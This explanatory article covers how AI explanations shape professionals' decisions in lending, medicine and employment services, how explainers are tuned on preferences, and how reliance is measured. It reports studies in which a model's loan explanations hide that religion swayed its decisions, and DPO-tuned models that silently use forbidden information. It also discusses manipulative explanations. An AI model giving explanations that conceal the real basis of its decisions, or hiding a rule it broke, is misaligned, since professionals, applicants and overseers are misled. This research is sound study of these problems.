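# How AI explanations influence professionals' decisions, and when that influence is appropriate

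## What does it mean for an AI explanation to influence a professional?

AI decision support is software that predicts an outcome or proposes a decision and leaves the final choice to a person. Banks use it to screen loan applications, radiologists consult it when they read scans, and employment services use it to estimate who will still be out of work in a year. Many of these systems show both a recommendation, which is the prediction or proposed decision without reasons, and an explanation, which should show why the system produced that recommendation. Explainable AI, the research field that designs these displays, developed because many of the most accurate models are opaque, and a person who cannot see how a model works has little basis for deciding whether to rely on it.

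An explanation can also change what a professional decides. Whether that change is good depends on whether the recommendation was right and on what information the professional had that the model lacked.

### One file, two kinds of influence

Suppose a loan officer at a mortgage lender reads an application and leans towards approving it. An AI system then displays a recommendation to deny the loan, giving as reasons that debt payments take up 48% of the applicant's income and that he has been in his job for only fourteen months. She denies the loan. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) describes much the same process as typical of mortgage lending, where the AI system proposes a decision, the officer reviews it and makes the final decision, and the applicant then receives that decision with an explanation.

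The word "deny" might have been enough to change the officer's mind, or she might have ignored it until she saw the reasons. Here, influence means the difference an explanation makes to the decision, for better or worse. Researchers cannot observe that difference in a single officer, because she cannot read the same file for the first time twice, so they compare groups.

In a hypothetical experiment, a lender randomly splits 300 loan officers into three equal groups and gives them all the same borderline application. In the group without AI, 40 officers deny the loan. In the group that sees only an AI recommendation to deny, 60 do, and in the group that also sees the reasons for the recommendation, 68 do. The recommendation therefore raised the denial rate by 20 percentage points, and the explanation added 8. Comparing only the first and third groups would make it easy to attribute all 28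 points to the explanation, so a study of explanations needs a group that sees the recommendation alone. The 8 points are also a net effect. The reasons might have led 15 officers to switch to denial and another 7, who found them weak, to switch to approval.

Researchers have to choose at random which officers see the explanation. If officers could open it whenever they liked, those who did would probably be the undecided ones with hard files, and their decisions would differ from everyone else's even if the explanation had no effect.

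Comparing decisions made with and without an explanation does not always isolate the explanation's effect. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) assigned online participants in the UK to five groups, including one with no AI help, one with a recommendation alone, and one with a recommendation and an explanation. The explanation group also received cues about the AI's uncertainty, so any difference between it and the recommendation-only group could come from either the explanation or the cues. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a design that isolates the explanation better. Participants acting as savers chose a pension portfolio, saw one recommended by an AI, and could then revise their choice. Some saw only the recommended weights, while others also read a verbal rationale for the same weights. The study separately varied whether the advice was bold or cautious, so it can test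 whether a rationale has a different effect for each type of advice.

A further problem with explanations written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, is that asking for a different style of explanation can also change the recommendation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for predictions with explanations in three styles. The predictions agreed across all three styles in 56 of 58 cases in one dataset and 55 of 58 in the other, and the researchers drew their test cases only from the cases where they agreed.

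Researchers also have to choose what to randomise, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists the options. A trial can give each person one condition throughout, switch people between conditions in a random order, or randomise case by case. With case-by-case randomisation, professionals who learn from the explanations on some cases may apply what they learned to cases without explanations. Some trials have everyone decide each case first without AI and then with it, but this doesn't show how many decisions would have changed on a second look without AI.

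*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that randomised whole job centres in a European public employment service. Professional counsellors there must judge each newly unemployed person's risk of staying jobless for a year or more. In three centres, 77 counsellors saw the algorithm's risk level and score. In three others, 79 counsellors also saw an explanation. Such a recommendation-only comparison is rare with real professionals and clients. But with only six centres, an unusual local labour market in one of them could be mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

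### Forms of explanation

The counsellors' explanation was a list of feature weights from SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the best-known method of its kind. SHAP uses cooperative game theory to calculate the average contribution of each fact in a file to the prediction. These contributions add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. For example, if the average applicant's predicted risk of default is 20% and this applicant's is 65%, SHAP might divide the 45-point difference into +30 for his debts, +20 for his short time in the job and −5 for his savings.

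Explanations of image predictions usually take the form of a coloured overlay on the regions that most affected the prediction, such as a patch of lung on a chest X-ray. For text, the words that mattered most are highlighted. Example-based explanations show similar past cases, such as three earlier applicants with nearly the same finances. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the outcome, for example that the system would have recommended approval if debt payments had been 41% of income. A narrative explanation, now usually written by an LLM, gives the reasons in prose, much as a colleague would.

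AI explanations take different forms, and whether they increase reliance on the AI depends on the form. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared similar past cases, feature weights, counterfactuals and if-then rules in a loan-approval task, with a separate group of participants for each. Another group had no AI, and a sixth saw only the AI's prediction. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) also used a lending task. Its participants, who did not need lending expertise, followed the AI in 70.7% of cases without an explanation, 68.4% with feature weights and 80.6% when the display included a negative predicted outcome.

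### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation: faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a human reader. They argue that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the stated reasons for the model's real ones.

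Narrative explanations are especially prone to sounding plausible without being faithful. A language model learns from text in which people give reasons, so it can produce the reasons a competent underwriter would give for a denial whether or not those reasons affected its output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) also argues that training on human approval may work against faithful self-explanation. Raters can judge whether an explanation sounds right, but not whether it accurately describes how the model produced its output.

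In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, varying one detail at a time. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its explanation for the rejection described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while its explanation for the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Either would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only that one.

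One flipped pair proves little, since LLM outputs vary from run to run. The researchers therefore counted flips in both directions and tested whether one direction was significantly more common. They also required that the model's reasoning cite the factor in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. Applicants from minority religions were approved 3.7 percentage points more often, and the reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flips. The effect is small, but the reasoning that was supposed to explain the decisions rarely revealed it, and a reader would have needed thousands of paired files to find it.

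An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words and would perform better, though the highlights reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) accordingly treats usefulness to the reader as a third quality that needs its own test.

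### Informing, persuading, manipulating

An AI that recommends denying a loan can explain the same recommendation in different ways. It can inform the loan officer by giving her a relevant fact and leaving her to weigh it, as in "Debt payments are 48% of income; the bank's guideline is 43%." It can argue openly for denial, as in "The ratio is well above the guideline and no savings offset it, so this loan should not go ahead." Or it can push her toward denial by appealing to her fear for her job, as in "Officers who approve files like this one tend to regret it at their annual review."

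Drawing on communication research, Marusich and colleagues define persuasion as intentional, non-coercive influence through symbols, usually language. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which works through reason, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which is covert and exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. These are adequate working definitions, though philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation.

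An AI explanation can be intended to influence someone whether or not the model itself intends anything, because people choose what to train the model for and what to ask of it. When Marusich and colleagues told GPT-4o to explain a prediction in a persuasive style, the intention was theirs. A bank that adjusts its explanations until officers stop overriding the system is also trying to influence their decisions, even if the wording is neutral. Neutral wording can also influence people considerably. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, the neutrally worded explanations most clearly raised the rate at which participants followed the AI.

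### What is special about professionals

Those participants were 320 people from an online platform who guessed strangers' incomes or whether pupils would pass a class. A loan officer differs from them in ways that affect how an explanation can influence her decisions.

Professionals have expertise, and therefore opinions about which facts matter. These opinions can protect them against a bad recommendation, but they can also backfire. Wan and colleagues found that counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature whose effect on the algorithm's prediction contradicted what they already believed. The researchers attribute this to the clash drawing counsellors' attention to that one feature and away from the rest of the file.

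A professional may also have information about a case that the model lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese small-business lender whose AI model uses over 20,000 variables. After the AI report arrives, a loan officer still meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes. Officers noted, for instance, that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest, or that a jump in debt had paid for a house renovation. Loans with notes of this kind tended to earn more relative to what the AI's own terms would have earned, although the effect was modest and the data are observational. In medicine, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which contextual information improved professional radiologists' performance on average, but AI predictions did not. If an explanation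 shows which facts the model used, the loan officer can tell whether the model has already accounted for the renovation.

AI explanations can also influence how professionals justify the decisions they are responsible for. Cheng and colleagues note that US consumer-finance rules require lenders to give specific reasons when they deny credit, and the Chinese lender requires its officers to document their rationale. An AI explanation provides ready-made text for both purposes. If that text is unfaithful, the officer may put her name to the wrong reason, and the applicant may spend a year paying down debts that didn't cause the denial.

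The decision affects the applicant in any case. The lender loses money when a loan officer approves someone who defaults, and it finds out about the mistake. But when the officer rejects someone who would have repaid, the applicant is harmed, and usually nobody learns that the decision was wrong.

### Liked, followed, better

Studies of explanations answer three separate questions, and an answer to one is no substitute for the others.

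Cheng and colleagues had three mortgage professionals compare explanations an LLM wrote before and after it was specially trained. The professionals preferred the trained version in 24 of 30 pairs. They made no lending decisions, so the result shows only which explanations they liked better.

In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the AI's explanation changed participants' decisions, but accuracy stayed about the same as with the prediction alone, because participants also followed the AI more often when it was wrong.

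In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), human evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm's help, with or without seeing its rationale. Showing the rationale barely changed how often the evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, as Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). It did change which cases they disagreed on. They got better at spotting cases in which the algorithm's factors conflicted, and their overrides more often corrected a real mistake. Someone who measured only how often the evaluators followed the algorithm would have concluded that the rationale had almost no effect.

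## How are explanation systems tuned on expert preferences?

The three mortgage professionals who compared explanations for Cheng and colleagues were judging a finished system. Preference tuning uses choices like theirs to train the model that writes the explanations. Chatbot developers use it to make answers more helpful and polite. In an explanation system, it makes the model more likely to write the kind of explanation that experts pick, which is good or bad depending on why they pick it.

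### From a choice to a reward

Suppose a lender wants its AI to explain loan recommendations better. The standard procedure goes like this:

1. The model writes two explanations of the same recommendation for the same file. One says that debt payments take up 48% of income, against a guideline of 43%. The other says that the applicant's overall profile points to elevated risk.
2. An experienced underwriter reads the file and both explanations, and picks one.
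3. After collecting many such choices, the developers fit a reward model, a second model that reads a file and an explanation and returns a single number. It should return higher numbers for explanations that underwriters would pick.
4. The developers train the explainer to write explanations that earn higher numbers.

The third step needs a rule that connects numbers to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparisons:

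$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the case, $A$ and $B$ are the two explanations, and $r(x,A)$ is the reward, a number that the reward model gives to explanation $A$ of case $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that the expert picks $A$ over $B$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the experts' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

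If experts pick $A$ 80% of the time, the odds are four to one, and the formula gives a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. A 50% preference rate gives a gap of zero, and 90% gives ln 9, about 2.20. The formula sets only the gap, so rewards of 5 and 3.61 fit the 80% as well as rewards of −2 and −3.39 do. The rewards therefore don't measure whether either explanation is good, and two bad explanations can be 1.39 apart. The formula also pools people. Five experts who each pick $A$ four times in five produce the same 80% as four who always pick $A$ and one who always picks $B$, so the gap doesn't show that one expert in the second group always disagrees with the rest.

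In the fourth step, the explainer writes an explanation, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring explanations more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the original model, because otherwise the explainer may produce strange text that happens to score well.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the explainer on the choices directly. *SAEExplainer* (2026) and *RewardExplainer* (2026), which both train models to explain the inner workings of other models, minimise the same loss. It uses the explainer's own probabilities to stand in for the reward:

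$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$\ell(x, y_w, y_l) = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen explanation of case $x$ (w for winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (l for loser). The loss on that choice is $\ell$, and training minimises its average over all recorded choices. The explainer's adjustable parameters are $\theta$. The probability that the current explainer would write explanation $y$ for case $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy from before training. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the explainer close to that copy.

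The expression inside $\sigma$ is again a Bradley–Terry gap, with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of the reward model's number. Before training, the explainer and its copy are identical, so the gap is zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. When $\beta$ is 1, reaching a gap of 1.39 on one pair requires making the chosen explanation four times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was at the start. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is four to the tenth power, about a million. Small changes per word can produce this factor because an explanation's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. In a text of 100 words, a shift of 15% per word is enough.

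### Who does the choosing

The DPO loss doesn't depend on who chose the preferred explanation $y_w$, or why. Expert time is expensive, so developers who apply DPO to explanations often get preferences from other sources. *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?* (2025) labels every explanation from a larger LLM as preferred and every explanation from a smaller LLM as rejected. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026), which explains the suggestions of recommender systems, uses LLM judges to score candidates for correctness, informativeness and linguistic quality. It uses human labels only to refine the judges' instructions.

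An LLM used in place of an expert to judge explanations has its own preferences. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) had several models rank explanations and found that DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o preferred the ones they had written themselves. These are older models, and newer ones may differ. But if a bank used a model with this bias instead of its underwriters to rank explanations, a system tuned on those rankings could end up writing like the model.

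Preference pairs can also be chosen by a measurement instead of a reader. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) has the model write five explanations of one decision, then estimates which parts of the input influenced the decision and which influenced each explanation. The explanation whose influences best match the decision's becomes the chosen one in the training pair, and the worst match becomes the rejected one. The DPO loss is the same, but it trains the model towards something close to faithfulness, whereas an underwriter's choices would train it towards whatever convinces underwriters.

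### LEXMA: tuned on decisions, judged by experts

LEXMA, the system that the three mortgage professionals judged, wasn't trained on expert preferences either. It is still the most useful case to examine closely, because it was built for a professional's decision and real professionals then compared its output.

Cheng and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and a public record of US mortgage applications from 2024. Each application has 41 facts, such as the loan amount and the applicant's income, along with the lender's decision to approve or deny. The model always writes a hidden chain of reasoning first, then a short explanation, then a decision.

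The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote an explanation and a decision for each of 30,000 files. When its decision differed from the lender's, the researchers prompted it once to identify its likely mistake and answer again.

The model then went through two stages of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. The first stage used 15,000 files. For each file, the model wrote a group of complete answers, and each answer scored 1 if its decision matched the lender's and 0 if it didn't. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score. If six of eight answers match, the average is 0.75, so each matching answer gets +0.25 and each of the others gets −0.75. Training then makes the matching answers more likely and the others less likely.

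The explanation comes before the decision, so this reward also affects how the explanation is worded. The researchers argue that training therefore selects explanations that lead to correct decisions. Training does push in that direction, but this doesn't guarantee that the explanations are faithful. The reward depends only on the final word, so if hidden reasoning has already determined the decision, the explanation could contain almost anything without lowering the reward.

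The second GRPO stage used 1,000 files to tune the tone of messages to applicants. A message earned one point for reading at or below a US eighth-grade level, and up to one more for politeness markers such as "thank you", with the full point given when they made up a quarter of the text. To keep tone from affecting decisions, the researchers used two adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that can be trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. They trained the correctness adapter in the first GRPO stage, then froze it and trained the tone adapter in the second. Explanations for loan officers use only the correctness adapter, while messages to applicants use both.

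Accuracy on applicants' messages fell only from 84.0% to 82.5% after the tone stage. The researchers take this as a sign that the separation worked, with the tone stage changing style without changing decisions.

The researchers' own precision and recall figures suggest the opposite. They imply that the model's overall approval rate rose from about 75% to about 88%, and that its approval rate for applications lenders had denied rose from roughly 30% to roughly 60%. The change was hard to see in the accuracy figures because most applications deserve approval by the lenders' standard. One plausible cause is that the model writes a warm, encouraging message first, and this message then shapes its decision.

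The loan officers' version had no such problem. Its accuracy rose from 62.7% for the untuned model to 75.7% after imitation and 84.5% after the first GRPO stage. Approving every application would have scored about 75%, and XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, reached 87.5%. All these figures measure agreement with lenders' 2024 decisions, not whether borrowers repaid.

Cheng and colleagues recruited three professionals as judges, two with more than twenty years in mortgage lending and one with fourteen. Each judge read ten applications, with one explanation from the untuned model and one from the tuned model in random order. They chose the tuned version 24 times out of 30, which is the 80% in the worked example. On five-point scales, the average rating rose from 3.4 to 4.4 for risk relevance, from 2.4 to 3.6 for explainability, and from 2.2 to 3.9 for decision appropriateness. Two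 judges found the AI explanations somewhat more useful than their current practice, and the third saw no material difference.

Experts picking at random would choose the tuned version 24 or more times out of 30 less than once in a thousand tries, so the preference is probably real. Its size is much less certain. If the 30 choices were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly 63% to 90%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5 to 2.2. But only three experts made all 30 choices, so the choices may not be independent. The total would also be 24 if two experts always picked the tuned version and the third picked it four times out of ten.

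The two explanations could also argue for different decisions, a problem that more experts wouldn't solve. Given their accuracy, the two models must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the test files. In one case printed in the paper, a borrower with an income of $42,000 wanted to refinance a $205,000 loan. The untuned model approved the application, while the tuned model denied it, as the real lender had. An underwriter who picks the tuned model's explanation may simply agree with the denial. Ratings changed most for decision appropriateness, which fits that reading. A test of the explanations alone would use only pairs that argue for the same decision.

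### Scores, filters and criteria

Experts can also give scores. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, propose SLOG, which writes guidance on chest X-rays without recommending a diagnosis. A doctor scores a small batch of texts for how well each supports a decision. A cheap surrogate model learns to predict those scores, and the text generator then trains against the surrogate by minimising

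$$\mathcal{L}(g,\mathcal{D}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[-s(z)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary language loss of the generator $g$ on the data $\mathcal{D}$, which keeps its text sensible. In the second term, $z$ is the generator's internal representation of a text, $s(z)$ is the score the surrogate predicts for that text, and $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. The loop then repeats with new texts and new scores.

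No doctor scored anything in the experiment, though. Banerjee and colleagues computed the "human judgments" from existing radiology reports, adding 1 for each condition present, subtracting 1 for each condition absent, and counting unclear or missing ones as 0. A report that rules out three diseases therefore scores −3 and one that finds three scores +3, although a doctor might find both equally informative. They tested only the surrogate and left evaluating the quality of the guidance to future work. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) describes a later system in the same line of work that improved decisions, but in a simulated scenario.

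Another approach filters the model's explanation without changing the model. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that people rarely give every cause of an event, and instead select the ones that matter to the listener. The researchers ask people which features they consider relevant in a few examples, train a small model to predict those judgments for new cases, and grey out the features predicted to be irrelevant. They suggest asking loan officers to rank the features that matter to an applicant's risk.

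In two studies of the method, online participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI that highlighted important words. In the first, 118 participants saw explanations, some of them filtered by their own input. Those with filtered explanations found the AI more useful, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. In the second, a panel of earlier participants supplied the input. On randomly sampled reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8% and over-reliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%, but perceived usefulness didn't change. On a fixed set of twenty reviews, accuracy didn't improve.

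One version made people like the AI more, and the other helped them judge better. The improvement in judgment was larger partly because the AI was wrong on half of the reviews shown, compared with its real error rate of about 15%. At that error rate, the gain would have been about 3 points instead of 7 if participants had followed the AI at the same rates.

Filtering makes an explanation less faithful to the model, so Lai and colleagues grey words out instead of deleting them. Suppose a lending model gives weight to the applicant's postcode, which the loan officer considers irrelevant. A relevance filter would fade out the postcode, the reason she most needs to see. The framework can instead put surprising features first, which the researchers recommend for finding a model's errors.

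Experts can also write down in advance what good reasoning looks like. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) did this for seven tasks in medicine, psychology and cosmology. An LLM drafted criteria from the research literature, and ten domain experts corrected them. One criterion, for example, was that age over 65 raises the risk of rapid sepsis. The experts left about 90% of the criteria unchanged, perhaps because the drafts were good or because people make few changes to a finished list.

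To score an explanation, an LLM splits it into $n$ separate claims and discards those that the input doesn't support. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and gives each group 1, 0.5 or 0 for complete, partial or no alignment. Each claim takes the best score among its groups:

$$\text{T-FIX score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k \in K_i} a_k$$

$K_i$ is the set of criteria that claim $i$ bears on, and $a_k$ is the group's score for criterion $k$. A claim gets 0 if it is discarded or bears on no criterion. For example, if an explanation of a sepsis warning makes four claims, and two align completely and two don't align at all, it scores 0.5.

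Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between this score and the accuracy of the model's predictions. They use it for evaluation and leave training on it to future work. Training on it would likely reward a model for omitting some of the real reasons for its predictions. For example, if a patient's age of 37 drove a prediction, the explanation would score higher if it left the age out.

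### What the explainer learns instead

None of these objectives includes the professional's decision. Bradley–Terry and DPO reward explanations that people chose, LEXMA's first GRPO stage rewards the model itself for agreeing with lenders, SLOG rewards explanations according to a predicted rating, and the other two reward matching what people consider relevant. Training that rewards better decisions would need to record what the professional decided after reading the explanation and whether that decision was right.

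Suppose the AI recommends denying a loan to the Chinese lender's borrower whose debt jumped because he renovated his house. One explanation describes a worrying pattern of rising debt in smooth prose. Another says clumsily that the model reacted to a single large debt in March. The second would help a loan officer see that the renovation explains the whole increase, but she might well prefer the first, and preference tuning would then teach the model to write explanations like it.

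An expert's choice between explanations is informative because she can check them against the case file, and she will often reject one that misstates the facts or cites something trivial. But like any rater, she can't see what led the AI to its recommendation, so beyond the facts in the file, her choice reflects how the explanation reads.

A model tuned on preferences is likely to learn fluency. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often favour plausible explanations over useful ones. Its experiment shows how a judge's preferences can shape a model's explanations. Volunteers from the public decided whether short posts were written by a person or an AI, using a list of features to look for. One group's lists came from a model trained by DPO, with an LLM as the judge. Even when a post was AI-written,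 the judge had picked lists that hinted at a human author in over 83% of cases. Volunteers who read the resulting explanations were right an estimated 51.0% of the time, compared with 63.7% for a group whose explanations came from a model trained on earlier human decisions. No group worked without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the DPO explanations reduced accuracy or just failed to improve it.

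Tuning could make explanations sound more confident in the same way. "This income cannot support the loan" reads better than "this income probably cannot support the loan, though similar borrowers often repay." If underwriters keep picking the first, the reward model will give higher scores to explanations that sound certain, whether or not the recommendation is right. This prediction is based on how the method works and would need testing on real underwriters.

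*Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) surveyed clinicians and found that they preferred free-text rationales to other forms of explanation. They judged an explanation's accuracy by whether it matched their own expectations. An explainer tuned on such judgments would learn to repeat a doctor's usual reasons, which is least helpful when those reasons have led the doctor to a mistake. This might not always hurt, however, because the job-centre counsellors whom Wan and colleagues studied made worse decisions when an explanation contradicted their beliefs.

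Preference tuning can also teach a model to hide what it did. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave an LLM maths problems with their solutions, but told it not to use the solutions. They then had a reward model pick the best of 16 answers to each problem. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that disclosed using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. When they trained with DPO on the reward models' choices, reliance on the forbidden information grew in seven of eight comparisons without a matching rise in disclosure. A reward model marks down answers that openly break the rule but cannot detect those that break it silently, and neither can a human judge who sees only the text.

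Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by including in the reward model's input whether the answer changed when they replaced the solution with an unrelated one. A lender could do the same with an applicant's postcode, but it would first have to suspect that the postcode affected the answer. The reward would also still depend on the explanation rather than on what the loan officer did after reading it.

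## How are usefulness and influence measured?

Researchers who evaluate explanations need to record what each person decided and whether the decision was right, as a lender does when it trains an explainer on decisions. Some studies record only one of these, and some record neither.

### Ratings and preferences

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people about it. They can rate its usefulness, typically on a scale of one to five or one to seven, or choose between it and an alternative:

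$$\text{mean usefulness} = \frac{\text{sum of all ratings}}{\text{number of ratings}} \qquad \text{preference rate} = \frac{\text{comparisons the explanation won}}{\text{comparisons made}}$$

Cheng and colleagues' mortgage explanations had a preference rate of 24/30, or 80%. A preference rate depends on what the explanation is compared with, and a rating depends on how generous the rater is. Neither measures whether anyone decided differently after reading the explanation.

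Sun found a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed it. Self-reports therefore predict behaviour to some extent, but leave about 82% of the variation in following unexplained. Participants who used the underlying evidence also tended to report relying on the system less, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". High reliance ratings may therefore come partly from people who check less.

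According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), Buçinca and colleagues found in 2020 that online participants' stated trust and preferences did not predict how well they performed on the actual decisions. Buçinca and colleagues also found that results from proxy tasks, which are artificial stand-ins for a decision, did not predict results on the decision itself. This work predates explanations written by modern LLMs, but a recent study found a similar gap among professionals.

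*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype with 16 hospital staff. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers who plan shifts, and four were registered nurses. Each person accepted or declined six AI recommendations for changing a shift plan, once with short explanations such as "reduction of overstaffing" and once without. In interviews, eleven people described the explanations as meaningful and useful, and several said explanations made them more willing to act on the recommendations. Yet participants accepted an average of 4.50 recommendations with explanations and 4.44 without. Their confidence in their decisions and their questionnaire scores for trust and user experience also barely changed.

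The explanations did change where people looked. The median share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the recommendations and their explanations rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people and partly replaced their own checking. They did not score which recommendations were right, so the study can't show whether this did any harm. The study was also so small that it could have missed a real change of half a recommendation, and three participants never noticed the explanations.

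### Adherence, switching and weight of advice

Behavioural measures start from the decisions themselves. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for the two most common, under slightly different names:

$$\text{adherence} = \frac{\text{final decisions that match the recommendation}}{\text{all final decisions}}$$

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the AI's answer}}{\text{initial disagreements with the AI}}$$

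Adherence is easy to measure because it needs only the final decisions. But it also counts every case in which the person would have given the same answer without the AI. If a loan officer and the AI independently agree on 70 of 100 files, her adherence can be 70% even if the AI never influenced her.

The switch rate leaves out those 70 files, but measuring it requires her to record a decision before she sees the recommendation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used this two-step procedure. Twenty of the 22 also used laypeople or crowd workers. The procedure may affect behaviour. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to abandon it. They may have become attached to it, in which case a professional who normally sees the recommendation straight away might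 switch more often than the experiment suggests.

For numerical judgements, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards the AI's figure. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose a property valuer first puts a house at \$300,000, sees an AI estimate of \$340,000 and settles on \$330,000. She has moved \$30,000 across a \$40,000 gap, so her weight of advice is 0.75. A value of 0 means that she ignored the AI, and 1 means that she adopted its figure. The measure is undefined when the two initial estimates are equal and erratic when they are close. If she had begun at \$339,000 and ended at \$342,000, it would be 3. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 could come from valuers who all move halfway or from a group in which half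 adopt the AI's figure and half ignore it.

Even if adherence, switching or weight of advice is higher than in a recommendation-only group, that doesn't show whether decisions improved. If the house was worth \$290,000, the valuer's estimate moved in the wrong direction.

### Splitting reliance by whether the AI was right

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that separate good switches from bad ones. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions case by case:

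$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one}}{\text{cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right answers kept against a wrong AI}}{\text{cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong}}$$

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Only a person who can tell right recommendations from wrong ones scores 100% on both.

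In an invented example, a loan officer decides whether to approve or deny 100 applications, then sees the AI's recommendation for each. She and the AI agree on 70 and disagree on 30. There are only two possible answers, so either she or the AI is right in every disagreement. The AI is right on 18 of the 30 and she is right on 12.

The officer keeps her decision whenever the AI agrees with her. With explanation A, she switches her decision on 15 of the 18 files where the AI is right and on 10 of the 12 where it is wrong. With explanation B, she switches on 12 of the 18 and 3 of the 12. Because she is imaginary, she can also read the same files afresh with no explanation, and then she switches on 10 of the 18 and 4 of the 12.

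| Measure | Recommendation alone | With explanation A | With explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence, all 100 files | 84% | 95% | 85% |
| Switch rate, 30 disagreements | 47% | 83% | 50% |
| RAIR | 56% | 83% | 67% |
| RSR | 67% | 17% | 75% |
| Net gain over her first decisions | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Correct final decisions out of 30 | 18 | 17 | 21 |

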